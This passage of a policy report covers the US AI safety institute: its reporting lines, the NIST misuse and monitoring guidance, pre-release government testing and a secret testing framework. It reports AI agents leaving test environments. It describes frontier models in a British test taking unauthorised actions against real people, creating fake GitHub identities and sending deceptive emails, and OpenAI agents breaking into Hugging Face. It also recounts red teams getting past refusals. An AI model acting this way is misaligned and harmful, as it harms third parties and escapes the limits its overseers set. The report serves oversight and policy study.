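In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the institute six months earlier, according to a Reuters summary. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decision-makers. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two anonymous former officials who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

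Critics fear that the White House will change or bury findings that would hurt the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could carry out policy in the public interest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

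Toh's argument gets some support from the make-up of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times. The group includes a consumer protection official but nobody from the institute or NIST. Trump has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so staff may reasonably wonder how he would react to an alarming test result.

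Supporters of the new arrangement say it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The June order against Anthropic supports the claim about prominence, because a direct line to the White House might have given the institute's test results more influence. The Commerce Department is also not an obviously better place for a safety office, since its main purpose is to promote economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the institute to another department for that reason.

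The evidence on funding is weaker. Lutnick invited Kratsios to help manage the institute in April, and Kratsios backed more resources for it in July. But in November the Associated Press still reported that the institute's annual allocation was $10 million.

In a June policy paper, OpenAI also called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the institute's testing. The company has an interest in the outcome, because national security officials might be quicker than civilian scientists to hold back a release. OpenAI may still be right about the institute's skills, but its support is weak evidence that the institute is independent enough.

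Much of the political control that critics fear existed before the institute's staff began reporting to the White House. By the end of June, the White House had removed a director, had an announcement taken down and stopped publication of assessments. The institute was never legally independent, since it belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss. The new reporting line may therefore give staff more influence without adding much to the White House's power over them.

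There is no public evidence that officials have altered a test result. The researchers' praise for Fable's safeguards, if Anthropic reported it accurately, suggests that they reached their own conclusions, because the praise did not help the administration's case for the export order. But the public learned of it from Anthropic. If the researchers had found the safeguards weak, the company would have had little reason to say so, and the institute had been instructed not to publish.

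## The safety guidance the institute has written

The institute cannot compel developers to do anything, so its influence on their safety work depends largely on written guidance. Its most thorough guidance is NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful models, which it released in two drafts and apparently never finished. Its later documents cover narrower subjects, such as running benchmark tests and responding when an AI agent acts outside its instructions.

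### How 800-1 differs from NIST's general AI framework

NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, before the institute existed. It is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a bank with a model that screens loan applications. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* summarises the framework's four functions: govern (give people clear responsibility for AI risks), map (identify the risks of a particular use), measure and manage. The original version was still current in April 2026, with a revision pending. In September, NIST listed a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure.

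A companion document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST announced the final profile and the first draft of 800-1 on 26 July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

800-1 is much narrower and concerns the deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", the category that Biden's executive order also used for its reporting requirement. The July 2024 draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), excluded bias, discrimination and false answers. The January 2025 draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also excluded accidents. The guidelines therefore apply to a model that helps someone make a weapon, but generally not to one that breaks out of a test environment on its own.

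They also apply only to "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what an attacker could already do with search engines, existing software and other models. If a textbook already explains a dangerous procedure as well as a model does, the model adds little risk.

### The seven objectives

The 2025 draft contains seven objectives and 20 practices for meeting them. For each practice, the institute gives recommendations and examples of records that could show whether a developer followed it.

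| Objective | What the developer should do | What it should document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, forecast the model's abilities from similar models, describe who might misuse it and how, and estimate the likelihood and harm | The models used for comparison, the list of threats and a risk assessment for each |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected abilities to safeguards, and plan the resources, timetable and release decision | How it chose the safeguards, why they are adequate and what it will do if they fall short |
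| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Assess the risk of theft, including by employees, and adjust or halt development if security is too weak | Evidence about the risk of theft and a summary of security measures |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test dangerous abilities during and after training, and have red teams attack the safeguards | Test results, methods detailed enough to repeat, and each red team's goal, expertise, time and access |
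| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards in proportion to the risk, estimate what risk remains, and consider changing or delaying the release | The safeguards, evidence that they work and the basis for the release decision |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse, prepare for incidents, protect people who report problems and pay outsiders who find flaws | Monitoring methods, the incident process and policies on disclosure and legal protection |
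| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish regular transparency reports, share methods with other organisations and report verified incidents | The public report, who receives further information and how incident reporting works |

The testing recommendations are especially demanding. NIST advises developers to get the best performance they can out of a model, for example by rewriting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, because an attacker might do the same. Red teams should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If they have less time or expertise than an attacker, the developer should consider making their task easier, because a failed attack may otherwise show only that the testers ran out of time.

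An appendix on hacking includes a simple calculation of marginal risk. Suppose a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in proportion, the model increases the harm from such attacks by 25%. The institute cautions that real effects are unlikely to be this simple, partly because each extra target may be harder to break into. A model could also make attacks more likely to succeed or enable more people to attempt them.

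### An example: releasing a model with strong biology skills

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, which it expects to be unusually good at biology. The company, the model and the results below are invented, but the steps follow the 2025 draft and its appendix on chemical and biological risks.

Before training Heron, the company looks at a similar model already on the market. That model gives useful advice when laboratory experiments go wrong, and the company expects Heron to do better because it will use more computing power. The company isn't sure how much better, so it schedules tests at several points during training.

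The company then describes who might misuse Heron, and for what. NIST suggests considering an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Heron cannot supply a laboratory or materials, but it might provide some of the practical knowledge a novice lacks. A trained scientist already has much of that knowledge, so the company decides that Heron could add more risk in the hands of novices. It asks the government for help estimating how many such people exist and what they might attempt, because the government has intelligence that a private company does not.

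The company next plans its safeguards. In its appendix, the institute lists laboratory assistance among the abilities that have important legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm. For these, it suggests checking users' identity and institutional affiliation and monitoring how they use the model. Help with evading biosecurity controls has almost no legitimate use, so the company plans to block it. The company also restricts its own employees' access to Heron's weights.

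After training Heron, the company first runs a cheap automated test. Heron answers biology questions as well as human experts, so the test cannot rule out danger. The company therefore runs an uplift study in which 80 novices attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Fourteen of the 40 novices who can use both Heron and the internet succeed, compared with six of the 40 who have only the internet. The success rates are 35% and 15%, a difference of 20 percentage points.

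The study has so few participants that a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. Heron might help novices barely at all or a great deal. The institute recommends samples large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and this study is too small to do that.

Meanwhile, a red team gets around Heron's refusals in three days. The company adds a classifier to block dangerous requests and repeats the exercise, and the team fails after two weeks of trying. The company now has to estimate the remaining risk, and the institute advises it to consider leaving a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after the release. The company could wait for a larger uplift study, release Heron only to approved laboratories, or release it to everyone with the new classifier.

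800-1 leaves the choice of option to the company, which compares the remaining risk with its own "risk tolerance" and records why it considers the risk acceptable. A competitor with the same results could make the opposite choice and still follow the guidelines.

### What changed after the first draft

The institute originally wanted developers to commit themselves earlier. In the 2024 draft, NIST recommended that they set a risk threshold for each threat and document the levels they considered unacceptable. Heron's developer might have decided before testing that it would not release a model that raised novices' success rate by more than ten percentage points. Anyone who saw that limit could have compared it with the study's result and asked why the company was going ahead with the release.

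In the 2025 draft, the institute replaced this practice with one on matching safeguards to abilities, and advised developers only to consider risks in the context of their tolerances. The advice on releases also became softer. The 2024 version advised developers to pursue only deployments "where misuse risk is adequately managed" and listed cancelling a release as an option. The 2025 draft mentions modifying or delaying it. The institute also stopped telling developers to rely on red teams of independent outside experts, and made independence one of several qualities to consider.

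Most of the other changes made the guidelines longer and more practical. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute says it drew on comments from more than 70 experts. It added the appendices on measuring risk, on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking, and put more emphasis on marginal risk. It also added advice for developers who publish their models' weights and for other companies that help distribute AI, such as cloud providers and app stores.

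Commenters on the 2024 draft disagreed about how much to ask of developers. SIIA, a trade group for software and information companies, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet explain how to carry them out. SIIA also thought the draft treated different models too much alike. The privacy group EPIC (2024) wanted strong incentives and accountability to get developers to adopt the practices. It saw misuse as an extension of older AI risks and thought it did not need a separate set of objectives.

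The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to ask for a way to report incidents after release and for attention to networks of AI agents, where one act of misuse can cascade. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also welcomed several changes, including more detail on when developers should carry out each task.

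The comments do not show why the institute dropped the thresholds. Dropping them made the 2025 draft more useful to someone running the tests but gave outsiders less basis for holding a company accountable.

The institute seems never to have issued a final version of 800-1. In August 2024 it expected to finish that year, according to MeriTalk. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and five days later President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. The comment period still ran to 15 March, and the institute could have continued, because it had also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, as a basis for the work. But the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records only that the consultation closed. NIST's web page *Guidelines* (2024) still listed 800-1 as a second public draft in March 2026, and the institute's news list included no final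 version that June.

### Later documents on testing and monitoring

After 800-1 stalled, the institute turned to evaluation methods. On 30 January 2026 it published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides evaluation into three stages: choosing a goal and a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is mainly for technical staff at developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside evaluators.

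A benchmark score can mislead if the model saw the questions during training, or if the evaluator uses settings that make it perform unusually badly. Reporting the method lets others check for such problems. Benchmarks alone are not enough to answer the question in the Heron example, because the danger there depended on what a person could achieve with the model's help. The institute took comments on 800-2 until 31 March and said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. It had not listed a final version by June.

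NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistical analysis of benchmark results. If two AI models score 81% and 83% on a benchmark, the gap may come from the particular questions used rather than a real difference in ability. The institute proposes a type of statistical model that can separate a system's ability from the difficulty of each question. NIST illustrates the method with results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method helps developers judge how far to trust a test result, but it doesn't help them decide how much danger to accept.

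NIST AI 800-4, from March 2026, covers models already in use. According to NIST, the institute held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research literature. It sorted monitoring into six categories, which Spoiled Lunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Despite its place in the series, 800-4 surveys unsolved problems and recommends no procedure for monitoring a model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* that practitioners repeatedly called for guidance on methods, which the institute had not yet written.

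The November 2026 draft covers uplift, which the institute had already addressed in an appendix to 800-1. That appendix recommended comparison groups, realistic time limits and several attempts at each task, because participants often improve after an early failure. NIST numbered the new draft SP 2400-801, so by number it is not part of the 800 series.

### Guidance on AI agents

The institute has also begun to address accidents, which it left out of 800-1. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to pursue a goal.

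The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so undermines limits its operator has set. For example, an agent might leave its test environment to look for useful files on another company's server. The definition excludes actions directed by an operator or attacker, so it wouldn't cover an agent that attacks the server because a criminal told it to.

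The practices begin with technical controls and staff preparation. The organisation should then monitor its agents and check that the monitors work. If something goes wrong, it should preserve evidence, shut down the unwanted activity and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. Finally, it should coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

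The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the institute launched on 17 February 2026, has a more commercial purpose. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents it as a way to help people adopt agents with confidence and to let agents from different companies work together. The work involves helping industry write standards and lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity.

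The work on agent identity has advanced furthest. When an agent uses an employee's login, investigators may be unable to tell whether the person or the agent took an action. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes ten design principles that NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published on 27 October. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and the system should keep a record that the agent cannot alter.

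More than 600 responses to a concept paper informed the principles. NIST acknowledges that existing technology does not fully meet all of them, and it plans demonstrations followed by a detailed practice guide. The work is relevant to frontier safety because limits on access could reduce the damage from a misbehaving agent. But most of it is for standards bodies and organisations that deploy agents, and it would not help a developer decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

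### The consortium and its "zero drafts"

NIST gets much of its outside expertise through its consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium has grown from about 200 members in 2024 to more than 280. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "Safety Institute" from the name, and gave it six task groups. ExecutiveGov reports that members work with NIST under cooperative research agreements and describe what expertise, data or technology they can contribute.

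One task group writes the zero drafts about AI testing, with input from consortium members and other interested parties. When NIST submits a draft to a private standards body, the body's committee can change or reject it.

A zero draft could save time, because a committee may agree faster when it starts from an existing text. It also lets people without a seat on the committee contribute. However, companies that build AI can influence the text twice, first through the consortium and again through the standards body. A weak zero draft could therefore become a weak standard that appears to have broad support.

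Outsiders have had little chance to check whether this is happening. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported at the time of the renaming that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Some of the consortium's influence has since become visible. Members of a newer task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents gave feedback on the October incident practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

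One of the other task groups covers templates for documenting models and tests, and another covers chemical and biological security. Their work could make companies' reports easier to compare. As ExecutiveGov describes them, none of the groups is responsible for deciding how much risk a frontier developer may take.

### What the guidance leaves to developers

The 2025 draft of 800-1 sets no numerical limit on risk, and the institute had some good reasons for this. NIST explains that evaluators find it hard to imitate real attackers, and that success on one task may not predict success on another. Safeguards often fail when someone rewords a request, and there are few ways to judge how well they would work in practice. A single national threshold might therefore have seemed more precise than it was, and new models could soon have made it obsolete.

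Those reasons apply less to the approach in the 2024 draft, which let each developer choose its own thresholds. A developer can set a limit before testing and revise it as methods improve, provided it explains the change. Without one, it can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results, when it has a launch date to meet. Some companies set thresholds in their safety frameworks, but the institute's current text does not ask them to.

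800-1 also doesn't specify what test results would show that a model is ready for public release. Terms such as "adequately managed" and "proportionate" leave that to the developer's judgement. This flexibility makes sense for a small company with a fairly weak model, but it is harder to justify for the handful of companies with the strongest models, which can afford more exact tests and whose mistakes could do the most harm.

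The draft also gives no one a way to check compliance. The institute suggests records that outside evaluators could review, but the developer decides whether to share them. The developer can also replace any recommended practice with its own and explain why the substitute works at least as well. Even for voluntary guidelines, NIST could have written a checklist that an auditor could answer clearly. The draft therefore left EPIC's request for accountability largely unmet.

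The same freedom makes it hard to find out whether developers have used the guidance. There is better evidence that evaluators use it. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, refers readers to 800-2 for advice on testing agents. The US institute says that 800-2 also reflects its experience of evaluating frontier models with leading US companies.

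A company's use of a recommended practice would not prove that the institute had influenced it. Developers were already using red teams and publishing system cards before the first draft of 800-1. In its 2025 draft, the institute even suggested that they consider aligning their transparency reports with their earlier public commitments. Stronger evidence would be a system card that went through the 20 practices and gave the company's reason for each departure, or a record of a company delaying a release because it had not followed one of them.

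## Government testing of models before release

Developers that follow the institute's guidance still run their own tests and judge the results themselves. The federal government also tests some models before release, under two voluntary arrangements. One is a set of agreements between the institute and individual companies, the first of which were made in 2024. The other is a scheme for models with strong hacking abilities, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House has kept the scheme's rules private. Neither arrangement gives officials legal power to stop a release.

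### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Each promised the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the institute in May 2026. The institute had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directions and the White House's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say which terms had changed. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but had published only a handful.

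### What happens during a test

A developer can let the institute test a model without handing over the weights. For CAISI's July 2026 report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, the institute accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, much as a business customer would. It downloaded the Chinese models, whose weights are public, and ran them on its own cloud servers. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

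Developers often give the institute a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, because refusals hide what the model can do. For example, a model that refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and solves the other 10 scores 10%. It gets that score even if it could have solved 80 of the 100 for an attacker who knew how to get around the refusals.

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the institute measured the American models' abilities with their "system-level" safeguards off. These are protections around the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The refusals developers had trained into the models remained, so the scores may understate what someone with stolen weights could achieve. The institute then tested the safeguards separately, on the versions the public uses.

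Testing models without safeguards carries risks. In July 2026 the British institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved on from their intended targets, and began building new network controls and live monitoring.

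The American institute leads its own tests, but some questions need experts from elsewhere in government. For example, a computer scientist may not be able to tell whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. So in November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. The members give the institute regular feedback, and evaluators from other agencies can join the tests.

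Hacking has received the most attention in the institute's published work, which also covers biology and, more recently, chemistry. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses, which it developed with the institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 frontier models got roughly half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

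The developer and officials across government can learn the results of a pre-release test, but the public learns them only if the institute or the developer publishes them.

### The joint tests of 2024

The institute's first published evaluations were of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024. The two institutes compared each model with older ones in hacking, biology and software development. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the older models solved 35%. The testers also found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases.

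Both reports appeared after the companies had released the models, so outsiders could not have used them to argue for a delay, but they did give the public an independent account of American models' weaknesses. Since then, the full assessments the institute has published have been of Chinese models.

### The assessments of Chinese models

| Published | Model | What the institute tested | Main result |
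|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight benchmarks, censorship and downloads | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks and cost | About eight months behind the US frontier |
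| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | Writing software exploits and attacking a simulated network | Well below the best US models, but above GLM-5.2 |

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The institute, then called CAISI, rated it equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

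The institute had better evidence. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of the nine were not public, which made it harder for any developer to train a model on the questions. On six of the public benchmarks, V4 came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. It did far worse on the two non-public ones and on a set of difficult hacking challenges:

- 46% against 79% in abstract reasoning;
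- 44% against 78% in translating programs into other programming languages;
- 32% against 71% in hacking.

The institute combined the scores by adapting item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The estimated probability that the model succeeds is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The institute then converts ability into points, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 received 1,260 points and V4 received 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

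The estimated lag of eight months depends partly on how the institute weighted its tests, a weakness that the statistical margin of error doesn't capture. The institute gave each of its five subject areas equal weight. V4's tests included three mathematics benchmarks but only one in abstract reasoning and one in hacking, so each of those two counted for three times as much as a mathematics test. Those two tests were also among V4's worst results, and the institute estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. Different weights could be just as reasonable and give a longer or shorter lag.

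DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The comparison is narrow, because GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the institute's criteria and the calculation covered only tasks that both models solved. The result still differs from NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which listed cost among DeepSeek's disadvantages.

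In its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description does not fit all of its results. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking benchmark, but Kimi scored 50.5% on another, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%. CAISI also reported that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and that few people had downloaded the model. Those findings may interest businesses and trade officials, but they are of little use in judging whether the model could help someone cause a disaster.

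The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 measured dangerous abilities more directly. The two institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. The most serious outcome would have been running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest models did it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

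The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST cautions that the network was built with a route for an attacker and had no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-protected company.

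Small choices by the testers can also change a score. The institute used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions in its GLM-5.2 assessment, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser test in that assessment but 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later, probably because of a difference in set-up. Such variation makes small differences between models unreliable, but it does not undermine the finding that the Chinese models trailed the American ones by a wide margin in hacking.

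The institute's assessments of Chinese models also include some results for American models, for comparison. On the browser test, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. But these few scores are not an assessment of whether the American models were safe to release.

### What EO 14409 set up

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Before the order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models.

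The order, as published on the White House website, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to consult NIST and others and produce a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for access. The NSA's director decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark measures hacking, a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

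Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, so if a company gives partners a long head start, the government could see the model months before the public does. News reports, such as the NPR story carried by Prairie Public, often describe the period slightly differently, as the 30 days before public release.

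Trump called off a signing in May because he feared the order would slow American companies down. That version would have given the government up to 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made testing mandatory. The final order instead contains a clause against mandatory licensing and preclearance.

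Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the clause does not let companies opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. A company can decline to submit its model, but the NSA can still test it after release and decide that it is covered. The order attaches no penalty to this label, but officials might still treat a covered model with more suspicion, particularly after the export order against Anthropic ten days later.

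Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret makes sense because developers who saw them could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. Secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold. They can ask the government, but outsiders cannot check whether officials give competing companies the same answer.

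The NSA also has an interest in using the models it assesses. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency's hackers are well placed to judge a model's hacking skills, but the abilities that might justify holding back a model also make it useful to the NSA. This is a reason for someone else to take part in the release decision.

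### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

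The White House did not publish the framework, though many observers had expected to read it. The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders know the contents mainly through people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it defines neither condition clearly. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials from across the administration would take part in the review, and employees would have limited access to the model during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to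 mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals did not address.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. This lets testers examine something close to the final product, with its safeguards in place. But it leaves less time to fix a serious problem, and it doesn't prevent accidents earlier in development. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, for example, were testing an unreleased model.

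The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House may have had little choice about excluding Chinese models, because their developers were unlikely to submit them to an American spy agency. The exclusion is a bigger weakness for American open-weight models. A company can add a safeguard to a closed model after launch or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models. Some of their developers are also unhappy with the exemption, and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

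Critics with different political views objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, compared the framework to a safety rulebook that only the companies could read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, worried that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Publishing the rules would let companies and Congress see when officials had departed from them, though it would not remove that danger.

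On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. Its request also covers the names of participating companies and the scheme's legal authority, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). No release was publicly known by early December.

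There is also no public confirmation that a company has submitted a model under the framework. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that his agency wanted access to "all the models" and that many conversations with frontier companies were under way. He did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased system. Even if reviews have begun, the change might be small in practice. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already taking place.

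### How much the tests affect releases

Neither the published parts of the company agreements nor EO 14409 specifies what happens after a bad test result. The digital policy project CADE notes in *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* that the consequences of a worrying result are unclear, and that the administration says the framework gives it no power to delay a release. In practice, officials can ask the developer to fix the problem or wait. If the developer refuses, they can look for another legal power, as they did with export controls in June.

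The limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that testing has influenced a release, though the export order against Anthropic had given OpenAI a reason to cooperate regardless of what the tests found. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published results that show whether the extra two weeks made the model safer.

In the recent system cards that Transformer compared, developers credited the British institute, but not the American one, with finding vulnerabilities. The American institute may have concentrated on measuring abilities, which would give companies fewer flaws to list. It has found important flaws before. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with discovering two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. The system cards suggest that the British tests have recently had more visible effects on products, but they don't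 prove that the American tests are useless.

Companies also hold back models for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra to the company's own safety standards. A government test could also have contributed, but there is no public sign that one did.

Publishing test results can be useful even if the test does not delay a release. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, argued in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that open results help other researchers and keep businesses away from unsafe models. The British institute still publishes results. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete the test, which had taken five months to build, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack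 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale, but companies that defend networks could use the warning. Americans learned of the result from the British agency, although the company that made both models is American and has a testing agreement with the US government.

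## How companies' own safety frameworks work

The developer normally decides what to do about the result of a pre-release test, whoever runs it. The largest developers have written safety frameworks to guide that decision. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

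### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

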